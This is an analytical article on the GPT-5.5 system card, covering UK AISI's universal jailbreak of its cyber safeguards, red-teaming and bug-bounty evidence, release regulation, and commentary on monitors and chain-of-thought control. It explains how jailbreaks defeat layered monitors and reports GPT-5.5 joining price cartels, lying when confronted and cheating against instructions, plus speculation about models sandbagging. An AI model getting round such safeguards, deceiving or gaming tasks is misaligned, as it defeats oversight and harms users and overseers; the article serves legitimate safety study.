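OpenAI held GPT-5.5 back from its API, which developers use to build models into their own software, for one day after launch. The company said the API needed different safeguards. Fortune had reported a similar concern in February, when OpenAI delayed full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because that access would let people automate the model at scale.

OpenAI published the system card on 23 April, launch day, and added two API measures in the next day's version. Developers who serve many people can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the developer. OpenAI also began working with customers who handle a lot of cybersecurity or coding work. For these customers, it either keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, so that staff can investigate, or exchanges threat information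 with the customer.

OpenAI had already described the same optional field for identifiers in its March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Developers have a good reason to use it, at least under the rules in force in late November. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that doesn't provide identifiers can temporarily lose all access because of suspicious traffic, while one that does may lose access only for the user concerned. But OpenAI learns only what the developer passes on, so if the developer lets one person open ten accounts, that person may appear as ten people.

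A more serious gap concerns business customers with zero data retention, a setting some have that means OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and replies. In March the company limited human review of suspicious accounts to products without this setting, because reviewers would otherwise have little to read. An attacker working through such a customer could therefore be hard to investigate afterwards. By November OpenAI was also blocking individual requests from these customers as they came in. In April, however, it kept its existing approach for API customers with little cyber use, who are the majority, and reported no separate tests of how well the API safeguards worked.

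### OpenAI's promotion and its own figures

In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-5.5's protections its strongest to date and "industry-leading" for a model with this level of cyber ability. It listed tighter controls on sensitive requests, additional protections against repeated misuse, and months of work with outside experts on how well the safeguards held up. The post's discussion of cybersecurity doesn't mention that UK AISI had broken the safeguards. Help Net Security's trade-press report, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards*, repeated OpenAI's claims the next day and didn't mention it either.

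The card's one set of numbers on the cyber safeguards measures how often the model, without the monitor, follows OpenAI's cyber policy on difficult prompts. Some of these prompts come from real use, with personal details removed. OpenAI wrote the others to cover rare situations.

| Model | Compliance on prompts from real use (production data) | Compliance on prompts OpenAI wrote (synthetic data) |
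|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.952 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.928 | 0.975 |

The failure rate on prompts from real use doubled from 3.6% for GPT-5.4 to 7.2% for GPT-5.5. Compliance on the synthetic prompts hardly changed. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase in failures or give the number of prompts. If there were about 300 or more, a gap this large would be unlikely to be due to chance.

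It isn't clear whether the failures were harmful answers or unnecessary refusals, because the prompts include both forbidden and legitimate requests and "policy compliance" could cover both kinds of failure. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI called what appears to be the same measure "not unsafe", which would count only harmful answers. If the measure still counts only those, GPT-5.5 gave more harmful answers. The training OpenAI used to make the model refuse less often is one possible cause, but the company doesn't say so.

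The scores can be compared only within the same card. GPT-5.4 scored 0.978 and 0.987 in its own card in March, and 0.964 and 0.973 in April. Either OpenAI changed the test or it updated the model.

Despite the drop, the whole set of safeguards could still have been OpenAI's strongest, as it claimed, because a stricter monitor can more than make up for a model that refuses less reliably. But OpenAI published no figures for the combined safeguards that would show this, and it gave less detail than in February, when it reported the monitor's accuracy and its red-teaming results. It gave even less support for "industry-leading", since neither the post nor the card compares the cyber safeguards with another developer's.

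On 14 April, OpenAI wrote that it expected versions of its current safeguards to be sufficient for "upcoming more powerful models". The card gives no date for UK AISI's test, so it is unclear whether OpenAI already knew the result when it wrote this.

### UK AISI's test of the cyber safeguards

OpenAI describes the test in four sentences of the system card. The company gave UK AISI a version of GPT-5.5 with its cyber safeguards, along with malicious requests the safeguards were meant to block. The institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew out forbidden content for every request, including in sessions where the model acts as an agent over many turns.

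OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguard stack and provided another version, but a configuration issue in that version prevented UK AISI from verifying whether the final set-up was effective. OpenAI released the model and said it remained committed to working with the institute on safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain what the issue was, how many requests it had supplied, or whether there was time to correct the version and test again before the launch. Transformer later used the unverified updates as its main evidence that companies should not decide alone when a model is safe to release.

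UK AISI had done a similar test on GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In about ten hours, it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of the requests when the testers could try each one up to 200 times (pass@200). The GPT-5.5 attack took six hours and worked on every request. The shorter time is weak evidence that the defences had become easier to break, because the testers had already practised on OpenAI's safeguards and the two sets of requests may have differed in difficulty.

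OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts GPT-5.5's jailbreak needed. If it usually worked the first time, it was a much more serious failure than if it took dozens of tries. A jailbreak that works only once in 200 attempts on average still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries, but it would be a nuisance to use, and hundreds of failed attempts might draw attention to the account.

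OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The ordinary model therefore has most of the same capabilities, and its safeguards keep the public from using them. A reliable universal jailbreak would give an attacker much of what OpenAI reserves for its most carefully vetted users.

OpenAI could reply that no single layer has to be perfect. In February it gave three reasons for accepting the risk of undiscovered universal jailbreaks: they would be hard to find, monitoring would still detect the people who used them, and the company could quickly fix any that became public. UK AISI needed only six hours to find one, which weakens the first reason. Few attackers have the institute's skill, but once someone finds an attack, others can copy it.

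The second reason depends on whether the layers fail independently. In GPT-5.3-Codex's figures, the monitor missed 22.2% of forbidden prompts and 11.2% of forbidden responses. If those misses were independent, only about 2.5% of harmful exchanges would escape both checks (0.222 × 0.112). A jailbreak makes them far from independent, because the attacker designs it to get past every check at once. The account layer has the same weakness. For GPT-5.3-Codex, flags from the safety reasoner triggered closer review of a session, so an attack that evaded the reasoner could also keep the account from being reviewed.

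An attacker would still leave traces, because failed attempts to develop a jailbreak would probably set off some flags. OpenAI also uses intelligence about known threat groups in its investigations. These are real obstacles for a person with one account. OpenAI doesn't say whether account enforcement was part of UK AISI's test, so it is unknown whether these obstacles would have stopped its experts. The third reason, fast repair, helps only with jailbreaks that OpenAI hears about, and criminals have good reason to keep an effective one secret.

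### Why blocking known attacks isn't enough

OpenAI's other evidence for its final configuration came from outside red-teamers it hired to attack the cyber safeguards, including in long agentic sessions, with requests chosen to test the limits of the policy. Their work helped OpenAI compare successive versions of the safeguards, and later versions held up better against previously seen jailbreak strategies. OpenAI reports that the version it launched blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns".

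That statement is narrower than it may sound. The card lists UK AISI's test separately from the red-teaming campaigns, and OpenAI doesn't say that it tried the institute's jailbreak on the launch version. It probably did, since rerunning a known attack is the obvious way to check a fix.

Even a complete replay of the known jailbreaks would provide little evidence about new attacks. OpenAI could keep adjusting the safeguards until every jailbreak on the list failed, so a perfect score would partly reflect those adjustments. A filter may block one version of an attack and miss another that uses the same idea in a different form. To learn how strong the repaired safeguards were, OpenAI needed people to try new attacks against them.

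If skilled testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, taking m hours on average, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−T/m). That chance falls to 5% when T is about three times m. To show with 95% confidence that experts now need more than 60 hours on average, OpenAI would therefore have to report about 180 hours of new attempts without a success. Showing that they need more than the old figure of six hours would take only about 18 hours, a modest amount of testing before the launch of a model this capable.

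OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the GPT-5.5 campaigns lasted or how many jailbreaks they found, though it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of that system and found 6 complete ones and 14 partial ones. That is one complete jailbreak per 229 hours, compared with about ten hours for UK AISI. In a second campaign lasting 2,151 hours, they confirmed 132 cases in which the safety reasoner had failed to block forbidden content. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway and said it would fix the gaps over time.

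The gap between 229 hours and ten shows how much depends on who does the testing. OpenAI remarked that its more skilled teams found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled ones spent longer and reported none. A company could therefore accumulate a reassuring number of red-teaming hours from people who were unlikely to succeed. The missing check by UK AISI therefore matters more than it would if all testers were equally skilled. The institute had already broken this product once, so its failure to break the repaired version would have been stronger evidence than a long list of old attacks that no longer worked.

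OpenAI knew exactly how UK AISI had broken the safeguards and had made several changes, so the launch version was very likely harder to break than the one the institute tested. The published tests can't show how much harder.

### The biological safeguards and the bug bounty

For biology, OpenAI applied the safeguards described in the GPT-5 system card. These safeguards also combine a trained model with a monitor, as OpenAI first did with ChatGPT Agent, the first system it released as High for biology. Expert red-teamers tested the safeguards with requests for dangerous biological help, some written by OpenAI and some by the experts. The experts could get the model itself to give forbidden answers with sustained effort, but the monitor identified the most important of these jailbreaks, and the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity ones.

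This is how a layered defence should work, with the next layer catching what the model's refusals miss. But the claim about the launch version again covers attacks OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of testers or hours. There is also less outside evidence than for cyber. SecureBio worked with the biological filters switched off and didn't test systematically for jailbreaks, and the card reports no government test of the biological safeguards.

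OpenAI planned to keep looking for new attacks after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five forbidden biology questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh conversation without setting off the moderation system. Applications opened on launch day, and Cyber Security News (2026) reported that testing would run from 28 April to 27 July. OpenAI invited red-teamers it already trusted and vetted new applicants.

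For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had offered the same top prize for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 for a team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. The GPT-5.5 bounty required half as many answers, which should make the top prize easier to win, but OpenAI didn't publish the questions and they may have been harder. The bounty covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, so it didn't test the ChatGPT website or the API. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the scheme a continuing private programme.

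A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications with OpenAI. There is a good case for keeping a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers it produces secret, since publishing either could help someone make a weapon. But the agreement went much further, barring participants from telling the public even whether they had defeated the safeguards.

OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of questions they got answered without revealing any method. Outsiders could then judge how well the safeguards had held. Without those figures, even an announcement that nobody had won the $25,000 would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the safeguards were strong or that few capable people had tried.

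## Transformer's case that companies should not decide alone

*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a short essay by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, argues that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the release was safe, and that no AI company should be deciding whether a model is fit for release. The newsletter Transformer published it on 24 April 2026, the day after the launch.

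### The argument and its concessions

Hashim's reasoning has five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 has dangerous hacking abilities, and OpenAI relies on safeguards to keep them from the general public.
2. UK AISI broke those safeguards with a universal jailbreak.
3. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but no independent tester could confirm that the new version worked.
4. OpenAI had no obligation to listen to its testers in any case.
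5. Therefore neither OpenAI nor any other developer should make the final decision on releasing such a model.

Hashim conceded that GPT-5.5 "might be totally safe to release", that the updated safeguards may well resist jailbreaks, and that monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts add protection. He objected that the public had only the company's assurance. He thought this might have been acceptable in 2023, but not now that models posed real risks to national security.

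The word "broken" appears only in the headline. In the essay, Hashim described UK AISI as a trusted evaluator with "immense technical expertise" and said it was "laudable" that companies let outsiders test their models before release. He called the exercise "limited" because the testers couldn't verify that a model was safe and the company didn't have to listen to them.

Those are separate complaints, and a government could fix either without the other. It could make companies wait for outside tests to finish but still let them decide, or it could give the decision to a regulator who has to rely on poor tests. The jailbreak and the failed retest mainly support the complaint about verification. The conclusion that no developer should decide also assumes that somebody else would decide better, and Hashim didn't say who.

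### How much a failure would matter

Hashim described GPT-5.5 as the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to UK AISI, and as able to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. He left out that its lead on the individual tasks was within the margin of error, and that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network nobody was defending. A reader could easily conclude that a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would reliably take over a company's network.

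A weaker claim is enough for the argument. OpenAI rated the model High, and its framework rules out releasing a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI had already accepted that a failure of those safeguards would matter. A low success rate is also less reassuring when there are many targets. An attacker with a foothold in 50 poorly defended networks who succeeded one time in ten would take over about five of them. Getting those footholds is a real obstacle, though, and UK AISI's test didn't include that step.

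The harm also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The same issue of Transformer reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V4, an open model that DeepSeek said was three to six months behind the leading ones. Anyone can run an open model on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor them. If open models trail by a similar amount in hacking, weak safeguards on GPT-5.5 would have given attackers a head start of several months. That is less harmful than giving them something they could never have had otherwise, but it isn't trivial. Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start.

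Nobody disputes the jailbreak, but UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a regulator who refused any model with a known jailbreak would have refused them all. Whoever decides whether a model can be released has to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. The standard might be that a jailbreak must take experts sixty hours instead of six, or it could also count monitoring and bans. OpenAI's framework contains no such figure, and Hashim didn't suggest one.

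### The unfinished check

Hashim wrote that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." This is slightly too strong, because outside red-teamers also attacked the safeguards, as Hashim mentioned. But OpenAI hired them and was the only source for their results, so the public had no independent evidence of whether a skilled team could break the repaired safeguards in a new way.

The check failed because of a configuration issue. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company refused access or that UK AISI lacked the skill. A fairly modest rule would deal with a fault like this:

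- The developer gives the tester the exact safeguards it intends to launch.
- The tester has a fixed period to attack them, and the period starts again if the version supplied doesn't work.
- The developer can't launch until the period ends, and has to publish the result.

The company would still decide whether to release the model. The deadline would protect it from a slow tester, and it would gain nothing by supplying a faulty version, because the period would then restart.

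The delay need not be long, since about 18 hours of failed expert attacks would have been good evidence that the repair had helped. European guidance suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks, which would have moved the release of GPT-5.5 to about 21 May if counted from launch day. A retest should take much less time, because the European figure covers designing an evaluation as well as running it, and UK AISI already had its requests and its attack.

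A rule like this would need an exception for urgent fixes. If a jailbreak became public after launch, OpenAI shouldn't have to wait weeks to block it. The company could ship the fix immediately and have it tested afterwards.

A bigger limitation is that the rule wouldn't stop OpenAI from launching even if UK AISI broke the repaired safeguards too. Publishing the failure before launch would put pressure on the company, since customers and governments could still object. With GPT-5.5, the public learned about the jailbreak on launch day. Hashim's other complaint, about legal force, matters if publicity isn't enough.

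### What the law required in April 2026

Two laws bear on Hashim's claim that a company has "no obligation to listen". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which almost certainly includes OpenAI. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

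Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the act's broad duties into specific commitments, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI has signed it.

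| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test the model? | No, but the developer must disclose how far they were involved | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
| Must the developer follow their findings? | No | No, but it must explain how they informed the decision |
| Who judges whether the risk is acceptable? | The developer | The developer |
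| What was the maximum fine in April 2026? | $1 million per violation | None until 2 August 2026 |

Hashim was therefore right that neither law required OpenAI to act on UK AISI's findings. "No obligation to listen" is less accurate for Europe, if listening means taking the findings into account. A signatory of the Code must give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must also make its safeguards "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks. By launch, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model and describes whether and how the evaluators' input affected that decision.

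OpenAI arguably failed to provide adequate access if it gave UK AISI a version that couldn't be tested properly and then launched without a retest. However, the Code doesn't require a government tester, and OpenAI could argue that its hired red-teamers met the requirement. The AI Office may have received a fuller account than the public, since signatories can submit their reports privately.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it doesn't prescribe particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can publish the required summaries in a system card on the day of release. The jailbreak and the unverified repair are the kind of information the law is meant to make public, but OpenAI disclosed them too late for anyone to act on them before the launch.

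SB 53 could still give a tester's findings some weight, because it makes a large developer's promises enforceable. California's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its published framework, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risks. UK AISI's jailbreak could in principle be evidence that OpenAI's safeguards didn't do this. But the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI, so a breach would be hard to prove. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

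SB 53 is also a rather poor fit for the danger Hashim described. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight" and it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a criminal jailbreaks GPT-5.5 and directs it through an intrusion, the attack may fall outside this definition, however large the damage. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, expert-level help to a human is enough. The European Code does cover hacking directed by humans, because its definition of cyber risk includes making attacks much easier for malicious people.

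The European duties were already binding when GPT-5.5 launched, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 101 days later. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists its powers from 2 August 2026, which include demanding access to a model, requiring a company to reduce risks, and having a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

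Even so, a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it launches a model. The Commission says it prefers to talk with companies first and use its formal powers if that isn't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

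### OpenAI's case for broad access

OpenAI defended wide release in its launch post, arguing that advanced hacking abilities "will become broadly distributed" whatever any one company does, so the best response is to get them to defenders quickly. If only a few dozen large organisations have a model that finds security flaws, a small hospital or a volunteer software project has to wait for them to share what they learn, while attackers will use similar models as soon as they are available elsewhere.

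Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared being at a disadvantage because Anthropic had largely limited Mythos Preview to American organisations. Restricting access also relies on the company's own security. Hashim pointed to a leak involving Mythos that week as a sign that Anthropic's security practices were inadequate.

OpenAI also has a more general theory of how to release AI safely, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company says it used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump, which led it to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. No group of testers can reproduce everything that millions of customers will try.

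Learning from release works well when mistakes are small and reversible, but it is a poor way to discover that safeguards don't prevent severe harm. OpenAI can answer that GPT-5.5 was still below Critical and that gradual releases give it practice before the stakes get higher. That argument is reasonable if OpenAI's monitoring catches misuse early, but monitoring was one of the safeguards whose strength outsiders couldn't check.

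The case for broad access also doesn't explain why OpenAI had to launch before UK AISI could finish retesting the repair. OpenAI already had nearly 200 early-access partners and a programme for verified defenders. It could have expanded both during a few more days or weeks of testing, so defenders would have lost little.

The same issue of Transformer quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussing Anthropic's handling of Mythos on *Core Memory*. Altman suggested that "fear-based marketing" is an effective way to justify keeping AI under the control of a small group that has declared itself trustworthy. He compared it to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

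Altman had a point about incentives, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public also advertises the model's power and gets to choose who may use it. But a company can have that motive and still be right about the danger, and UK AISI's tests had found real hacking ability in both companies' models. If a company's warnings can be marketing, so can its claim to have "industry-leading" safeguards, and buyers have no more reason to accept one than the other without a check. Altman's scepticism therefore supports independent verification better than it supports leaving the decision with OpenAI.

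### Auditors and outside ratings

A profession of private auditors is one alternative to relying on companies or governments. Transformer reported that AVERI, which promotes the auditing of AI companies, had endorsed an Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261. The bill would build on SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act by adding verification that companies follow their own safety policies.

The argument for auditors is that SB 53 lets a developer describe its own compliance, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the description is true. An auditor with access to internal records could have read OpenAI's Safeguards Report, asked what the configuration issue was, and found out whether anyone reran UK AISI's jailbreak on the launch version. Auditors could also specialise and compete, and they wouldn't depend on one government's budget or priorities.

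However, such an audit is only as demanding as the policy it checks. OpenAI's framework doesn't commit the company to waiting for outside testers, so an auditor could have found the GPT-5.5 launch compliant even though the repair was unverified. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to add minimum requirements, such as a completed test of the final safeguards. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the companies choose and pay them. Licensing auditors could help, because lenient ones would risk losing the right to work, but its effect would depend heavily on the rules for granting and withdrawing licences.

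Another proposal would have outsiders rate a model's risk but leave the release decision with the company. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, argues that independent bodies should determine whether a model has reached a threshold, because companies have a large commercial interest in the answer. It notes that the GPT-5.5 card includes outside evaluations for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for AI self-improvement. Hashim didn't raise this gap, which is wider than the one he wrote about because it involves a missing outside test rather than an unfinished one.

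An outside rating of GPT-5.5's cyber risk would probably have changed little, because the external results supported a High rating and none pointed clearly to Critical. The uncertainty was about the safeguards, which a capability rating doesn't measure.

### A government power to block releases

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to another analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to third-party audits, before a developer released a model. It would also have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, notes that the bill attracted massive lobbying and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed SB 53 the following year.

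The best argument for letting a government block a release starts with competition. If OpenAI alone had waited for UK AISI, it would have risked losing customers to a rival that didn't wait. A rule for every company removes that risk, so even a developer that wanted to be careful might prefer it. The people who would suffer from a major cyberattack also have no say in OpenAI's decisions. A democratic government answers to them, and it may have secret intelligence about who is likely to misuse a model.

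In April 2026, though, it wasn't clear which government body could have used a veto well. UK AISI had tested the safeguards, but it was British and wasn't a regulator even in Britain. CAISI was American, but its published work on GPT-5.5 covered the model's abilities and not its safeguards. Giving CAISI a veto that month would have left the decision to a body that, as far as the public knew, had not tested those safeguards.

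A veto could also make testing harder. OpenAI voluntarily gave both institutes versions of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. If testers could stop a launch, a company would have a reason to share as little as possible and to treat every finding as the start of a legal dispute. Lawmakers can make access compulsory, as the EU has done, but the EU will still need enough skilled people to use it.

### Objections to any gate

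Critics of requiring government approval before release worry about delay, because officials who approve a model that later causes harm will be blamed, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they refuse a safe one. *What Should Be Done*, from the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, described a version of this problem after the US government began restricting releases later in 2026. It said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission, and that the answer to every request would be "no" until there was a standard.

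That objection applies to pre-release testing without published requirements, and a government could meet it by publishing some. The requirements would have to state how much expert effort a model's safeguards must withstand, a figure missing from this whole debate. The fear of an indefinite wait is justified until the government sets a clear figure and a deadline for the tester, which would let a company estimate the delay in advance.

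Unpublished standards also make it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike. This was a reasonable worry in April 2026. Transformer reported that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also reported that the Commerce Department had lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and then changed its mind during onboarding. Neither report shows that politics affected a test result, but a company would reasonably want a right of appeal before giving such an agency control over its main product.

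Government testing before release can also favour large firms, because a month's delay is easier to survive with billions in the bank. Large companies can also afford to influence the rules. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million. Lawmakers have tried to limit the burden on smaller developers. SB 53 reserves its strictest requirements for companies above its revenue threshold, and the European Code lets small and medium-sized firms submit less detailed reports.

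Such exemptions are risky because a small company can also release a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further laws. A release rule based on a model's measured abilities would cover those companies, but every model that might qualify would first have to be tested.

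## Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the card

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the GPT-5.5 system card in his newsletter about a week after the launch. He thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, though its greater skill at working on its own and operating computers added a little risk. But he called the card "stingy" compared with the ones Anthropic had just published for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. He wasn't confident that OpenAI's tests would have found a new danger if GPT-5.5 had brought one, and a release rule based on a model's measured abilities depends on such tests.

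Hashim's complaint in Transformer was about who acts on a test result, while Mowshowitz's is about how much the tests can reveal. UK AISI's jailbreak was a clear finding, but nobody outside OpenAI had the power to act on it, and better tests wouldn't have changed that. Giving a regulator a veto wouldn't address Mowshowitz's complaint, because the regulator couldn't use it against a danger that no test detects.

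### Too little testing, or too little published

The card may be thin because OpenAI tested little or because it published little. Some evidence suggests the latter, which a longer card would fix. SecureBio's own report on GPT-5.5 is far more detailed than OpenAI's summary of it, and OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group judged the cyber safeguards from an internal version of the report.

Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had barely tested some subjects and had tested others in the wrong way. The only bias result compares answers to users with typically male and typically female names. On mental health and self-harm, OpenAI counts replies that break its policies, while Mowshowitz wanted to know whether the replies help or harm the person. OpenAI does grade the quality of health answers with a test called HealthBench. GPT-5.5's length-adjusted score was 56.5, compared with 54.0 for GPT-5.4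 and 57.7 for the much older GPT-5. But HealthBench doesn't show how the model treats someone in a long conversation about self-harm.

The card doesn't mention model welfare, the question of whether a model has interests that matter morally. Mowshowitz had written a long, harsh post about Anthropic's work on the subject for Opus 4.7. This gives companies an awkward reason to disclose less, since Anthropic's fuller disclosure gave him more to criticise. He again criticised OpenAI's omissions in *GPT-5.6*, calling the card for the next family of models "a light read" that left out much of what Anthropic includes.

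### Confidence from the general picture

Mowshowitz's confidence in GPT-5.5 came mainly from the "gestalt", his overall impression of the model, including how people were reacting to it. His follow-up post, *GPT 5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, collects many of those reactions. Most users described a solid upgrade, especially for well-specified programming tasks. Andon Labs, which has models compete in running simulated businesses, reported that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying to suppliers or withholding refunds, both of which Opus did. Mowshowitz added that GPT-5.5 would join price cartels and sometimes lied when confronted about it. Another tester found that it often cheated or took shortcuts even when told not to.

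Reports like these are decent evidence about general ability and common behaviour. If GPT-5.5 had been an enormous leap, its users would probably have noticed within days. But the reports are poor evidence about rare misbehaviour, or about dangerous skills that few people try to use and that OpenAI's filters block.

Mowshowitz recognised a similar limit in the tests. He thought OpenAI would have caught a very large jump in ability, or misbehaviour bad enough to make the model much less useful. He didn't think it would reliably catch a "jagged" capability, meaning a skill far ahead of the model's general level. The ExploitGym results, published in May, contain a mild example. Mythos Preview was better at developing exploits overall, but GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, which a general impression of the two models would not have suggested.

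A reader of the review's LessWrong copy, *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, thought impressions were useless as a warning. If OpenAI releases models in small steps, each will seem only slightly better than the last, and people won't react strongly to any of them. On launch day, Altman had called gradual release "a big part of our safety strategy". The reader speculated that OpenAI kept the steps small partly to avoid safety worries, but the argument doesn't depend on the motive.

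The argument works best against comparisons with the previous model. But Mowshowitz also judged GPT-5.5 in absolute terms, as still far from the edge. To judge later models the same way, he would need to know roughly where the edge is. Tests with fixed thresholds are the natural way to find out, and he thought OpenAI's were thin.

### The prompt-injection score

GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the attacks in OpenAI's prompt-injection test. Mowshowitz thought this score was far too high for a realistic test. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, and he assumed that in practice it would be about as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 or modestly worse.

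OpenAI says the test uses "known" attacks, which partly answers Mowshowitz. If the company trains its models to resist attacks it has already seen, one would expect a nearly perfect score. Past scores have also differed widely, with GPT-5.1 resisting only 64.9% of the attacks and GPT-5.2 resisting 97.1%. The test is useful for checking whether old weaknesses have come back.

Mowshowitz was right that the score can't show how often a new attack would succeed, which is what someone who connects their email to ChatGPT needs to know. The lower score may be worse news than he suggested, because GPT-5.5 was failing against attacks OpenAI already knew about.

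### Misbehaviour the monitor doesn't expect

OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour checks for a list of specific kinds of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz thought it would catch flagrant examples of those kinds but miss other misbehaviour.

OpenAI had tested for this problem by removing categories from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still noticed nearly all the serious cases, though it often graded them too low to normally reach human reviewers. The instructions also have a catch-all category for other misbehaviour. However, OpenAI had already found and labelled every case in that experiment, so the sample couldn't have included a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

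To find out what the monitor misses, OpenAI needs cases discovered another way. IT Brief UK's report on an earlier OpenAI disclosure described one such check, in which the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This is useful evidence, but employees are most likely to report visible problems, such as a deleted file, and least likely to notice careful deception.

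Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI never defines its severity levels, and he guessed that level 3 meant "actual big trouble". According to IT Brief UK, the highest level covers rare and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, and no real conversation had reached it in five months of monitoring.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz later credited OpenAI for its openness after the company paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and described in detail what had gone wrong. He still rejected monitoring as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions.

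### Unable or unwilling to control its reasoning

GPT-5.5 almost never followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. Mowshowitz objected that this inference assumes the model was trying to follow the instructions. He said it might lack any motivation to write its reasoning the way a user wants, and that he had seen no suggestion of how to test for this.

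In the research behind the test, OpenAI reported that models often write in their reasoning that they are breaking the instruction, and then keep breaking it. The models seem more likely to be unable to follow the instruction than indifferent to it, though an indifferent model might also write this and continue.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, gives more detail on the same research, which they did with OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its final answers but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, so it usually understood them and was willing to obey them in its answers. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance by at most four percentage points. Prompts optimised to increase control worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

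Readers of that study on the forum raised much the same doubt as Mowshowitz. One asked whether newer Claude models might be deliberately doing badly, since they scored lower than older ones. The study's team replied that this was unlikely. They thought a more likely cause was more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results, because it had reduced control in other models, but they offered this only as a hypothesis.

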